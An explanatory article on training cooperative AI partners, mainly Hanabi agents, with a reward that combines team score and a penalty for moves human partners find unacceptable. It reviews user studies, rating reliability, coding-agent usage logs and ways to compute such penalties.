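# Training collaborative AI on both team results and what human partners find acceptable

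## Why a high-scoring AI can be a poor teammate

Collaborative AI is software that pursues a goal together with a person, such as a partner in a cooperative game, a programming assistant, or a robot that shares a workbench. Developers commonly train it on the team payoff, which is the objective result of the joint task, such as the game score or the share of tasks solved. This payoff doesn't measure how the person experiences the partnership, and in experiments with the card game Hanabi, people disliked some AI partners even when the score was good. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) proposes rewarding the AI for the team payoff and subtracting a penalty for moves that a person would perceive as bad. The proposal grew out of an experiment that the group, based at MIT Lincoln Laboratory, published in 2021.

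### Reinforcement learning

Most of the AI partners in this research learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program finds out by trial and error which actions bring reward. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game-playing programs, describes the program as an agent that acts on an environment. In a board game, the environment is the board with its rules, and its state is the position of the pieces. When the agent takes an action (a move), the environment passes into a new state and returns a reward, a number that can be positive or negative. Nobody labels moves right or wrong in advance, so the agent tries them and, over many games, shifts towards the ones that brought more reward.

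What the agent learns is a policy, the rule by which it chooses an action from what it observes. A policy can fix one move for each situation, or give each possible move a probability. To compare policies, one adds up the rewards of a whole game into the return:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first move, r₁ the reward for the second, and so on. The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks later rewards. *Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) defines the value of a policy as its average return, and the aim of learning as finding the policy with the highest value. For games such as chess and Go, Plaat sets γ to 1, so that a point late in the game counts as much as an early one.

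Training pushes the agent only to increase its total reward. If the reward is the game score, training won't discourage a habit that doesn't lower the score, however much it irritates the agent's human partner.

A cooperative game also needs a second player. In self-play, an agent's partner is a copy of itself, and in cross-play it is a separately trained AI agent. If V(π₁, π₂) is the average score when policies π₁ and π₂ play together, the self-play score of π₁ is V(π₁, π₁), and its cross-play score is V(π₁, π₂) for some π₂ from another training run. Self-play is fast because copies of a program can play each other without waiting for a human, but the copies can settle on a private code that no outsider understands.

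### Hanabi

Hanabi is a cooperative game for two to five players, and the research described here uses the two-player version. The deck has fifty cards in five colours. Each colour has three 1s, two each of the 2s, 3s and 4s, and one 5. The players build one stack per colour, in order from 1 to 5. Each player holds five cards and sees the partner's hand but not their own.

On each turn a player plays a card, discards a card or gives a hint. A hint names one colour or one number and points out every card in the partner's hand that matches. Players may not communicate in any other way. The team starts with eight hint tokens, uses one per hint, and regains one by discarding a card or playing a 5. The team gets a strike for playing a card that does not fit any stack, and the third strike ends the game. Otherwise the game ends when all the stacks are complete, or after each player has taken one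 more turn once the deck runs out. The score is the number of cards on the stacks, up to a maximum of 25.

Because hints can contain so few words, people infer a lot from which hint a partner gives and when. Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari (2026) measured these inferences in *The Convention Gap*. For each card played, they calculated the exact chance of failure given only the literal content of the hints and the visible cards, then subtracted the actual failure rate. In 425 games from a public Hanabi site, people's plays failed 26.2 percentage points less often than the literal information predicted. In simulated games between rule-based AIs, plays failed 0.6 points more often than predicted. The site's community publishes its own system of conventions, so casual players would probably show a smaller gap.

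In games analyzed by the same researchers, people took about the same literal risk with each of three AI partners (a 38 to 41% chance of failure), but their plays failed 14.4% of the time with one partner and 34.4% with another. The partner with the 34.4% failure rate was the only one that did not choose its hints by reasoning about intent.

An AI can therefore score very well with AIs like itself and badly with people. *The Hanabi Challenge* (2019), which made the game a standard benchmark, reported that learned agents from different training runs scored only slightly above zero when teamed with each other. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (2021), by Siu, Peña and colleagues, collected the scores published up to then. One learned agent, SAD, averaged 24.0 in self-play and 3.0 in cross-play. A later one, Other-Play, was trained with a method designed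 to prevent private codes. It averaged 24.1 in self-play, 22.5 in cross-play and 15.8 with people. Test conditions differed between papers, so small differences mean little, but Other-Play scored 6.7 points lower with people than in cross-play.

### The 2021 experiment

Other-Play was the best agent of its day at teaming with unfamiliar AIs. Siu and colleagues compared it with SmartBot, the strongest Hanabi program that follows hand-written rules. They expected people to score higher with Other-Play and to prefer it.

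Twenty-nine adults each played a practice game, then three games with one AI partner and three with the other, without knowing which was which. The researchers varied the order across participants. After every game, the players rated twelve statements from 1 to 7 about how well the team played and whether they understood the agent's intentions, trusted it and felt comfortable with it. At the end, they answered eight questions comparing the two partners directly.

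Scores did not differ significantly between the partners (p = 0.709, meaning that if the two were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 71% of the time). With 29 people playing six games each and a new shuffle every game, this does not show that the partners were equal. But it does make it hard to blame poor results for the players' dislike of Other-Play. The group favoured SmartBot on seven of the eight comparison questions, including preference, trust, understanding and reliability, and only mental workload came out even. MIT Lincoln Laboratory reported in its own news account that all 29 participants preferred the rule-based partner, whereas the paper reports the preference as a result for the group.

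Three players reached 24 points in a game with Other-Play, one short of perfect, yet all three then chose the most extreme answer available in favour of SmartBot. Over three games with each partner, all three had scored more with Other-Play, two of them about twice as much: 57 points against 28, 68 against 48, and 70 against 35.

Players complained that Other-Play ignored them. "I gave him information and he just throws it away," one remarked after the agent failed to act on several hints. According to the MIT Lincoln Laboratory account, another player said the stress of the agent's bad play gave them a headache. A third said the rule-based partner was dumb but workable, while the learned one knew the rules but did not play like a member of a team. Some players gave up on the learned agent, which may explain the even result on workload, since a player who has stopped trying to coordinate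 has less to think about.

The 19 players who rated their own experience above 5 out of 7 judged Other-Play more harshly than the 10 novices did on teamwork, comfort and mutual understanding, while the two groups rated SmartBot about the same. Siu and colleagues suggest that experts rely on recognising familiar situations, which an unpredictable partner makes impossible. As support, they note that more experienced players tended to score higher in SmartBot games, but not reliably in Other-Play games. The two correlations (0.25 and 0.19) are too similar to be strong evidence. The ratings are better evidence, and they matter in practice because experts are likely to be the first users of such systems at work.

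People can still like learned partners, and the score still matters. In a later study with 241 participants, the same group found learned agents that people rated above the rule-based ones. *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (2026) had 66 people play with three AI partners, and 48 of them ranked the highest-scoring one first. That partner averaged 476 points against 370 and 356 for the others, a lead that is hard for players to miss. When partners' results are closer, other factors seem to decide which one people prefer.

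Another Hanabi experiment shows how easily bad play and a strange style get mixed up. In *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues, 2026), 94 students played with a human, a rule-based agent and a learned agent. On a six-point scale of perceived cooperativity, the human averaged 4.1, the rule-based agent 3.7 and the learned agent 2.4. But the learned agent had trained only with the rule-based one, and agents trained with a single partner tend to make more mistakes with anyone else. Its low rating may reflect bad play as much as a strange style. The 2021 experiment is more useful here because its scores showed no clear difference between the partners.

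### Dominated moves and short horizons

To turn complaints like these into something a training program can use, the researchers needed a precise idea of a senseless move. They took one from game theory. A dominated move is a move for which a better alternative exists whatever the other players do. In symbols, a move a is dominated if there is another move a′ such that

u(a′, b) > u(a, b) for every b,

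where b stands for anything the other players might do and u is the resulting payoff.

Suppose the red stack in Hanabi has reached 2, and the AI knows from hints that one of its own cards is a red 3. Playing the card is sure to score a point, while discarding it scores nothing and uses up one of the only two red 3s. Siu and colleagues class this discard as dominated because the AI could have played the card instead. To the human partner, who can see the card and probably gave the hints, the AI looks like it is throwing away a sure point.

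That judgement counts only the payoff from a single turn. The case can be less clear over a whole game, because the discard earns back a hint token, and the team may lose nothing if the partner holds the other red 3 and knows it. Siu and colleagues deliberately consider only one turn because they want to predict how people react, and people cannot follow every line of play to the end. They rely on bounded rationality, the economist Herbert Simon's term for decision-making within the limits of what a mind can process.

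Some direct evidence suggests that people look only a short way ahead. Collins, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games*, had 302 people play board games that were almost all new to them. A computer model that looks one move ahead predicted their choices better than a model that looks about five moves ahead, and better than random choice. The researchers then showed recordings of these games to 314 other people and asked what the player should do next. The one-move model again fitted best. The second result is closer to teamwork, because a person judging a partner is also watching someone else's move.

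However, the players were beginners, and the games were competitive with nothing hidden. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) cites earlier research on a single board game, which estimated that people look four to six moves ahead, counting both players' moves, and further as they gain expertise. A move that looks like a blunder to a novice may therefore make sense to an expert. A one-turn test is best understood as a cautious lower limit that picks out moves nearly any attentive player would notice.

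### The proposal

The 2021 paper already contained the seed of the idea, in a remark that future agents might get a reward that more heavily penalised "trust-breaking" moves. In 2025 Siu and colleagues made it more definite. They expect people to prefer teammates that maximise the team payoff while avoiding any strategy a person may perceive as dominated. Training should therefore reward both, with data from their experiments helping to set the balance. They put this forward as a hypothesis for later work and trained no agent on it themselves. In its simplest form the reward is

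R = team payoff − λ × acceptability penalty

The acceptability penalty is the amount subtracted for behaviour that human partners see as poor. The acceptability weight, λ (lambda), is how much team payoff one unit of the penalty is worth.

The penalty applies to moves that human partners perceive as dominated, whether or not they are. A perfectly trained agent would avoid truly dominated moves without it, because they lose points. Real agents are imperfectly trained and still make some plain blunders, which both the score and the penalty discourage. Other moves look like mistakes at first but pay off many turns later. The score rewards these moves and the penalty discourages them, so whether the agent learns to make them depends on λ, the weight on the penalty. In an invented example, one policy averages 20 points a game with three penalised moves, and another averages 19 points with none.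 If each penalised move adds one unit to the penalty, the first policy earns 20 − 3λ and the second earns 19, so training favours the second when λ exceeds one third. When λ is zero, the agent is trained on the score alone.

Siu and colleagues also mention addressing the conflict by telling the person beforehand about such moves and the reasons for them. Unlike a penalty, this would not change how the agent plays.

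The formula doesn't specify what to measure or whose reactions to measure, and the choice of people matters because novices and experts disagreed sharply about the same partner. Researchers then have to turn the measurements into a penalty that a computer can calculate without a person present, because reinforcement learning takes far more games than people can play. In the 2021 experiment, a session with six games and a practice round lasted between one and a half and two and a half hours. A program can count discards of playable cards, but it can't directly observe what a partner perceives, and a list of countable moves will miss some of what annoys people.

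The penalty could be combined with the payoff at each move or once at the end of the game. Either way, it must be able to change which policy is best, unlike potential-based shaping, which adds rewards without changing the best policy. Designers must also choose the size of λ, because game points and questionnaire ratings come in different units and the rules of Hanabi don't specify how many points a partner's goodwill is worth.

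## Measuring what human partners think of an AI

Developers need a record of what people dislike before they can penalise an AI for it. The four main ways to get one are to give people a questionnaire after play, ask them to compare two partners directly, provide a button to press when the AI makes an odd move, or study logs of what users accept and undo. A questionnaire records an overall impression but not the moves that led to it. Button presses identify specific moves, but a player may complain about several of them and still like the partner.

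In their 2025 Hanabi experiment, Siu and colleagues used a questionnaire, a comparison and a button with the same players.

### The 241-person Hanabi experiment

The group looked for properties of an AI that predict how people will rate it and can be calculated without human participants. They gathered publicly available Hanabi agents and had every agent play 125 games with every other. From these games they calculated each agent's average scores and how often it made certain moves. They chose eight agents that differed widely on these measures.

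Three of the eight agents follow hand-written rules: SmartBot, HolmesBot and RandomBot, which makes any legal move at random. The other five learned to play. One was Other-Play, the agent that players disliked in 2021, and another was Any-Play, whose training rewarded diversity. The remaining three were levels 1, 2 and 4 of off-belief learning, a method that keeps agents from relying on private codes. The level 1 agent uses only the facts of the game and infers nothing from its partner's choices. Each higher level assumes that its partner plays like the level below.

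Each of the 241 participants played eight games, four with one agent and then four with another. The researchers chose the agents and their order at random and did not tell participants which agents they were playing with. The first game in each set of four was for practice. Participants received $5 plus $1 for every point of their average score.

After each set of four games, participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale. Siu and colleagues added up six of the answers to get the teamwork rating:

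- the bot and I have good teamwork
- I understand the bot's intentions
- the bot understands my intentions
- I trust the bot to do the right thing
- the bot is predictable
- the team would perform well in a future game

The paper gives the range of this rating as 0 to 35, although six answers scored from 0 to 6 would reach 36. The sum leaves out two statements about how well the player and the bot had played. Performance still affects the rating through the last of the six statements, so the rating does not purely measure how the partnership felt. Because the answers are added together, a partner that is predictable but untrustworthy can get the same total as one that is trustworthy but hard to predict.

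At the end, participants answered seven questions comparing their two partners, including which they preferred, trusted more and found easier to work with. Comparing partners helps reveal small differences because the same person judges both by the same standard. But it only ranks them, and someone who disliked both can still prefer one. Each participant had also worked with only two of the eight partners.

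### What a questionnaire picks up

Attig and colleagues developed two questionnaires about AI partners and tested them on 409 people in three studies. One, the Perceived Cooperativity Scale, has 14 statements, including one that the agent "made clear what it wanted to achieve". Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the answers to different statements go together, averaged 0.93 out of a maximum of 1.

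A high alpha means the statements measure something in common, but it doesn't identify what. Scores on this scale correlated 0.74 on average with ratings of the partner's competence and 0.57 with ratings of its warmth. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relationship.) When the Hanabi partner was a human, the correlation with competence rose to 0.84. People who fill in a questionnaire about cooperation therefore seem to be largely reporting how capable the partner was.

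The other questionnaire covers the sense of being a team. Its weakest part is the three statements about the person's own contribution, which had an alpha between 0.37 and 0.50 in the Hanabi games, too low to treat them as one measure.

Ratings may also depend on when participants learn whether their partner is a human or a machine. After the games but before the questionnaire, Attig and colleagues told participants which they had played with. The human partner's small lead over the rule-based agent may therefore partly reflect what people think of machines in general. In the 241-person experiment, both partners were AIs and participants knew it, so this problem does not affect comparisons between agents.

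### What predicted the teamwork rating

Siu and colleagues counted three kinds of move. For each, they took the share of the agent's turns in a game:

- **Discarding a card known to be playable.** This is a dominated move, as in the example of the red 3.
- **Playing a card known to be unplayable.** This is also dominated, because it costs the team a strike and the agent always has another option.
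- **Playing a card known to be playable.** This scores a point at once. Over a single turn no move does better, though another move may pay off more later.

"Known" means that the agent had enough information from the hints and the visible cards to be sure.

They also measured how varied an agent's moves were. Action diversity is the entropy of the agent's moves,

H = −Σ p(x) log p(x),

where p(x) is the share of turns on which the agent makes move x, out of 20 possible moves. An agent that makes the same move every turn has a diversity of zero, and one that uses all 20 equally often has about 3.0. Action-response diversity is the same calculation for pairs of moves, the partner's and the agent's reply. Instantaneous coordination measures how much one player's move reveals about the next player's move.

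The table gives each measure's correlation with the teamwork rating. RandomBot is so unlike the others that the researchers calculated most of the correlations twice.

| Measure | With RandomBot | Without RandomBot |
|---|---|---|
| Score with the human partner | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Self-play score | 0.45 | 0.17 |
| Cross-play score, partners trained by the same method | – | 0.23 |
| Cross-play score, partners of other kinds | 0.37 | 0.05* |
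| Action diversity | −0.09* | 0.30 |
| Action-response diversity | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Instantaneous coordination (curved fit) | 0.52 | 0.33 |
| Discarding a card known to be playable | −0.45 | −0.20 |
| Playing a card known to be unplayable | 0.33 | 0.06* |
| Playing a card known to be playable | 0.42 | 0.17 |

*Not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

The score that people achieved with their partner predicted the rating only weakly. It accounted for 12% of the variation in ratings (the squared correlation) with RandomBot included and 4% without it. That is surprisingly little for a game in which players cannot talk and earn money for points. Discarding playable cards predicted the rating no better, and without RandomBot its correlation was as strong as the score's, with the opposite sign. These figures support adding a penalty for such discards to the score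 more than replacing the score with that penalty.

Siu and colleagues found it striking that an agent's self-play score predicted participants' ratings better than its score with those participants did. This holds only when RandomBot is in the data (0.45 for self-play, 0.35 for the score with participants). Without RandomBot, the score with participants is the better predictor (0.20, against 0.17 for self-play). Luck may also play a part, since each participant's score comes from three shuffled decks, while the self-play average comes from many more games.

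Action diversity has the strongest linear relationship once RandomBot is excluded, but it would be strange to reward it, because RandomBot has the highest diversity of the eight, at 2.91, and the lowest teamwork rating. The researchers doubt that the result would carry over to other work. On a production line, for example, people may want a partner that repeats the same action. They expect the payoff and dominated moves to carry over better, because both apply to almost any joint task.

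The off-belief agents were among the highest rated. The level 4 agent also had the best self-play score, 24.2, and almost never discarded a card it knew to be playable. Other-Play and Any-Play had the best cross-play scores with agents of other kinds, 16.4 and 16.1, compared with 12.5 to 14.8 for the off-belief agents. But Other-Play and Any-Play scored lower than the off-belief agents when playing with people, who also rated them lower. This is evidence against using cross-play as a substitute for human testing. The experiment also can't show whether the off-belief agents were popular because they played well with people or because they avoided obvious blunders, since they did both.

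Other-Play and SmartBot received similar teamwork ratings. Siu and colleagues describe this as largely in line with earlier work, but in 2021 players clearly preferred SmartBot. Discards of playable cards don't explain that preference, because in the AI-only games SmartBot threw away a card it knew to be playable on 0.4% of its turns and Other-Play on only 0.1%. Other-Play did play cards it knew to be unplayable somewhat more often than SmartBot, on 1.2% of turns compared with 0.8%.

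### The "questionable move" button

The correlations link an agent's habits in games with other AIs to the opinions of people who played with it later. The button gives more direct evidence. It was labeled "Partner's Last Move was Questionable", and participants could press it whenever they agreed. The researchers gave no examples of questionable moves, to avoid influencing participants' judgment, and told them that pressing the button would not change how the partner played.

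Of the complaints that followed a discard by the AI, 13% were about discarding a card known to be playable, and of those that followed a play, 43% were about playing a card known to be unplayable. Such moves were rare in the AI-only games, where, excluding RandomBot, no agent discarded a known-playable card on more than 0.5% of its turns or played a known-unplayable one on more than 1.2%. People therefore appear to notice these moves and object to them. A firm estimate would require knowing how often the moves occurred in the games with people and what share of them drew a complaint. The 13% and 43% also seem to cover all eight agents, including RandomBot, which discarded a known-playable card on 4.1% of its turns in AI-only games.

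A penalty built on the two dominated moves would miss about 87% of complaints about discards and 57% of complaints about plays, which had other causes. Players may have objected to losing a card that the team needed later, or to a partner acting against the evident meaning of a hint. The penalty would also miss every complaint about a badly chosen hint, because neither dominated move is a hint.

A complaint button ties each complaint to one move, but some irritation builds up over many turns, such as when an agent keeps ignoring hints. People also differ in how readily they press the button, and a player who has given up on the partner may stop pressing it altogether. A lack of presses therefore doesn't prove that the player was content.

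### How far the Hanabi results can go

Correlations that use an agent's self-play score or discard rate rest on only eight agents, or seven without RandomBot, however many people rated them. These figures come from the AI-only games, so everyone who played with SmartBot has the same value for each. The number of participants therefore makes the correlations look more secure than they are, and adding another unusual agent could change the result.

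One or two agents can reverse the sign of a correlation. With all eight agents in the data, people appear to prefer partners that play cards known to be unplayable (a correlation of 0.33). This is probably because RandomBot and HolmesBot lose so early that they rarely have enough hints to know that a card is unplayable. Removing RandomBot brings the correlation close to zero, and removing HolmesBot as well makes it negative, with a p-value of 0.003, about equal to the study's corrected threshold of 0.0028.

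Bad discards have a different problem, a floor effect. Every agent except RandomBot made them on only 0 to 0.5% of its turns. With so little variation, the regression slopes, which could be used to set λ, are uncertain.

Many of the measures also rise and fall together, because the researchers used existing agents instead of building agents that differ in one respect at a time. For example, an agent that avoids blunders usually scores well too. Siu and colleagues got unstable results when they put all the measures into one regression, so they tested each measure separately. The proposed penalty assumes that bad discards lower an agent's rating even when its score stays the same, and separate tests can't establish this.

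Most participants came from an MIT research pool, and others from university mailing lists. The researchers did not record their age, cultural background or experience with AI, but did ask how familiar they were with Hanabi. Of those who answered, 93 rated their familiarity at 4 or higher out of 7, and a similar number were complete beginners. The published correlations combine the two groups, even though experts and novices had disagreed about Other-Play in 2021.

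### Warmth and competence

Hanabi players share a single score, so a partner can be clumsy but not selfish. *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation* (McKee, Bai and Fiske, 2022) uses Coins, a game in which a partner can be either. Two players of different colours walk around a small room picking up coins. A player earns a point for every coin they take, but if the coin is the other player's colour, the other player loses two points. Both do best overall if they stick to their own colour.

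The researchers trained two agents to maximize only their own points and two to also give weight to the other player's points. In each pair, one agent played as trained, while random actions replaced half of the other agent's moves. People then rated the agents on warmth (how well-meaning they seemed) and competence (how able they seemed). Psychologists have found that people judge one another along these two dimensions.

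In the first experiment, 101 people played 12 one-minute rounds, three with each agent. They rated the agent after every round and stated a preference after every two rounds. A statistical model using the points people earned explained about 36% of the variation in their preferences, while one using their ratings of warmth and competence explained about 44%. In the second experiment, with 99 people, the rules were changed so that nobody could lose points, and the figures were 21% and 50%, respectively.

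The third experiment tested whether people act on such impressions. Each of 301 participants played one round with one agent, rated it, and then chose whether to play the next round with the same agent or alone. Warmth and competence ratings again predicted the choice better than points did (24% against 10%). McKee and colleagues call this choice a revealed preference because people show it by what they do. The choice affected how much money participants earned, which gave them a reason not to answer just to please the experimenter. It also resembles the decision that matters in practice, whether to keep using a system.

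Nearly all of the effect came from warmth. In the first two experiments, people preferred agents that seemed less competent, and in the third, competence made no clear difference. McKee and colleagues had not expected the preference for less competent agents and leave the explanation open. Under the game's rules, a selfish partner does more damage when it is good at collecting coins, which may explain the preference. Participants did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the efficient one. One participant wrote of a selfish partner, "I felt anger and hatred towards this green character."

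These results support measuring more than the score, with two reservations. In the first two experiments, the same person gave the impression and the preference within minutes, so a general liking for the agent could explain both. And much of what people called warmth was probably the agent's refusal to take their coins, which has no equivalent in Hanabi. Even so, Hanabi players form views about a partner's warmth. In the study by Attig and colleagues, ratings of a partner's warmth correlated between 0.43 and 0.59 with its perceived cooperativity.

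### Whether ratings are stable

A rating is a poor basis for training if the same person would give a very different one tomorrow. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that this is often the case in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train chatbots on people's judgments of the chatbots' answers. They start from survey research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but gave one because they were asked.

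Ghafouri and colleagues sort ratings into four types. Some come from people who have no preference but answer anyway. Others reflect preferences that people form on the spot, which depend on the wording or on whatever comes to mind. Some are measurement errors, for instance when a person misreads the task. The rest express genuine preferences, and only these should go into training without further precautions.

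Their evidence comes from two collections of ratings. In PRISM, people scored chatbot answers. The researchers found 683 cases in which the same person had scored two nearly identical exchanges, and in 136 of them (20%) the scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 points on different occasions. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various requests were. When two requests meant the same thing in different words, a person's ratings were within 15 points 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version.

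The team looked more closely at 44 PRISM cases in which identical exchanges received scores at least 15 points apart. They attributed 25 to people having no preference, 14 to preferences made up on the spot, 4 to measurement error and 1 to a genuine but unsettled view. Little can be concluded from these counts about ratings in general, because the team examined only inconsistent cases and had to infer the causes from the content.

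Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the PluriHarms raters gave harm ratings about 13 points lower than the rest. Averaging over many people would remove most random inconsistency, but not a systematic difference like this one. Leaving out the most inconsistent people changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, since somebody who rates almost everything near 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Carelessness is another possible explanation, but the team reports that the problem persisted among people who passed attention checks.

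Ratings of a teammate are probably more stable than this. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves expect people to have stable preferences where the differences in quality are clear, and a person who has just played several games with a partner has something concrete to judge. McKee and colleagues had each participant rate each agent after three separate rounds. On a scale where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement between the ratings was 0.68 for "warm" and 0.57 for "competent". The ratings were therefore far from random, especially as the agent's play also varied from round to round, but a single rating is still very noisy.

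Participants in the 241-person Hanabi experiment rated each agent only once, so nobody can check how stable their ratings were. Even if they had repeated the questionnaire, participants could answer consistently but interpret the same statement differently. A beginner may think that a bot "understands my intentions" if it plays the card they pointed out, while an expert may expect it to follow a system of conventions.

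### What users keep and what they undo

Outside the laboratory, most people don't fill in questionnaires. Chen, Malhotra and colleagues (2025), in *How can we assess human-agent interactions?*, asked users of OpenHands, an AI programming agent, to rate it from one to five stars each time it stopped work. Only about 5% responded. The average rating was 4.07 stars, but those who didn't respond may have felt differently.

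The team tried to predict the missing ratings from 15 features of each session, such as the mood of the user's messages and whether the agent had uploaded its code to the shared project. The best model's predictions had a correlation of 0.29 with the real ratings, about as weak as most of the Hanabi measures. The ratings also differed from benchmark results. GPT-5 beat Claude Sonnet 4 on six of seven programming benchmarks, but users rated Claude Sonnet 4 higher on four of the seven corresponding kinds of task.

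Logs include silent users, because everyone who uses the software leaves a record. Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool, tracks what it calls the Keep Rate, the share of the agent's changes still in the user's code after a fixed time. Some evidence suggests that such figures reflect people's opinions. *AIDev* (2026) cites a study by Ziegler and colleagues in which the share of suggestions that programmers accepted was a better predictor of how productive they felt than coarse measures of output. The study also found that acceptance varied widely between users and over time, so a change in the figure may reflect a change in who is using the tool.

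Accepting a change is weak evidence of approval if the user hasn't looked at it. According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse*, developers using Cursor accept almost half of AI changes without reviewing them by hand. Approval can also be temporary. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which programmers later deleted 18% of the AI code they had accepted and heavily rewrote another 7%.

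One study compared two years of editor logs from 800 developers with a survey of 62 others. In the logs, developers who used AI wrote much more code than before and deleted much more. Survey respondents reported higher productivity but little change in how they worked. The logs and the survey came from different people, so this doesn't prove that anyone misreported. But people may find it hard to notice some changes in their own behaviour, and a questionnaire would then miss them.

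*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed public record, with almost 18,000 coding-agent sessions from programmers who agreed to share them. Of the code the agents wrote, 59.4% ended up in the version the user saved to the project, and users chose not to keep most of the rest. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns and pushed back in another 45.7%, by correcting it, rejecting its work or reporting a failure.

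A correction doesn't always mean that the user is displeased. An AI model that rated the sessions for overall success gave 87.5% of them at least 50 points out of 100, and human raters reached similar results on a sample. Correcting a draft is a normal part of programming, and a log entry doesn't show whether the user was exasperated, though the wording of their message might. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) classified messages to a programming assistant at Google as positive, negative or neutral, to get feedback from people who never press a rating button.

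A high survival rate is just as ambiguous. When the agent wrote nearly all the code in a session, users kept 65.0% of it, compared with 55.9% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues warn that the higher figure may reflect better work or less checking. Code written almost entirely by the agent also introduced about 3.2 times as many security flaws per line as jointly written code.

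## Turning human complaints into a penalty

Training a Hanabi agent can take tens of millions of games. Dizdarević, Hammond and colleagues (2025), in *Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge*, trained each of their Hanabi players for 5 billion steps, or roughly 75 million games at about 66 moves per game. The 241 participants in the experiment by Siu and colleagues played fewer than 2,000 games in total.

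Developers need a formula that stands in for human judgment during training. Let c(h, a) be the penalty for making move a after game history h. The acceptability penalty for a whole game is the sum of c over the agent's moves. Developers can get c from hand-written rules, a model trained on complaints, a comparison with human play, or language models that act as the human partner or judge the interaction.

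### Hand-written rules

The simplest penalty counts dominated moves. For a discard, c is 1 if the card is certain to be playable and 0 otherwise. For a play, c is 1 if the card is certain to be unplayable. Such rules need no training data, but the program has to work out what is certain. It counts the copies of each card that nobody has yet accounted for and that fit the hints:

P(playable) = unseen copies of playable cards that fit the hints / unseen copies of all cards that fit the hints

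Hints also carry negative information. If a hint points out every 3 in a hand, the other cards are not 3s. *Evaluating and Modelling Hanabi-Playing Agents* (2017) notes that such exclusions can add up over a few turns until a player knows a card is playable.

The result depends on whose view of the table the program uses. Suppose the white stack has reached 3, the other four stacks have reached 2, and the discard pile has no 3s. The human holds the other white 3, without knowing it, and no other 3s. The human has pointed out a single 3 in the AI's hand. The AI discards it, and it turns out to be a red 3.

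The deck has two 3s of each colour, and one white 3 is already on its stack. Of the nine 3s left, eight are playable and the other white 3 is not. The AI can see that white 3 in the human's hand, so it knows its own 3 is playable. The human can see that the AI's 3 is red. But based only on what both players know (the stacks, the discard pile and the hints), the AI's card could still be the white 3.

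| Knowledge used | Chance that the card is playable | Penalty? | Penalty if the other white 3 were still in the deck? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's | 8 of 8 (100%) | Yes | No (8 of 9) |
| The human's | 100% | Yes | Yes |
| Common to both | 8 of 9 (89%) | No | No |

Siu and colleagues count moves based on what the AI knows. This is fair to the AI, which is never penalised for a mistake it could not have recognised. But the human in the example might not object to the discard, since as far as they know the AI had reason to fear a strike. A rule based on the human's knowledge would instead penalise the AI for discarding playable cards that it could not identify, and would teach it to hold on to cards it knows nothing about.

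Common knowledge fits the proposal best, because the human can verify that the AI knew better. *Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a way to calculate it. Its "V0 belief" assigns probabilities to each card using only the public information about that card. A refined version repeatedly adjusts these probabilities for what the other cards in the players' hands are likely to be. A designer could also penalise discarding any card with, say, a more than 85% chance of being playable. That would catch the discard in the example whichever knowledge the program used, but it would also punish reasonable caution.

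None of these calculations includes conventions. Many players hint at a card mainly to get their partner to play it, so they would see the AI's discard as ignoring a clear request, whatever the odds. *Knowledge and Common Knowledge of Strategies* (2025) describes a more complex case with three players. One player hints at a 2 in the third player's hand. The second player works out that she must hold the 1 that has to be played first, and plays it, although nobody has hinted at her card. If she discarded the 1 instead, a rule based on the literal hints would not penalise her, but her partners would have good reason to complain.

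As the complaint data showed, an agent could avoid every dominated discard and still make most of the discards that people object to. A rule based on common knowledge would catch the same moves or fewer, because anything that is certain from public information is also certain to the AI. Designers can add more rules, such as one against discarding the last copy of a card the team still needs, but someone has to think of each one.

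### A model trained on complaints

Developers can also let a model learn which moves draw complaints. Each move by the AI becomes a training example with a label y, which is 1 if the human pressed the "questionable move" button and 0 if not. The model outputs a probability p, and training reduces the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)]

If the model predicted a 10% chance of a complaint and the move drew one, the loss is 2.3. At 60% the loss would have been 0.5, so training raises the predicted chance of a complaint for similar moves. The penalty is the trained model's predicted probability of a complaint, c(h, a) = p.

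The closest large-scale example predicts praise instead of complaints. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to estimate the chance that a user of Meta's chatbot would put a heart on a reply. Users did this for only about 0.1% of replies, so a model that always predicted "no heart" would almost always be right. The team therefore assembled a million examples, 10% of them with hearts. The model received up to ten turns of the conversation along with the user's latest message and the reply.

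Adding extra examples of rare complaints to the training data inflates the predicted probability of a complaint. In a hypothetical Hanabi example, players complain about 2% of moves, and the developers raise the share of complaints in the training data to 20%. To correct a prediction p, they convert it to odds, p/(1 − p), and multiply by about 0.08, which is the real odds of a complaint (2 to 98) divided by the odds in the training data (20 to 80).

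| Move by the AI | Model's output | Corrected chance of a complaint |
|---|---|---|
| Hints at a playable card | 5% | 0.4% |
| Discards a card the human has just pointed out | 60% | 10.9% |
| Plays a card it knows to be playable | 2% | 0.2% |

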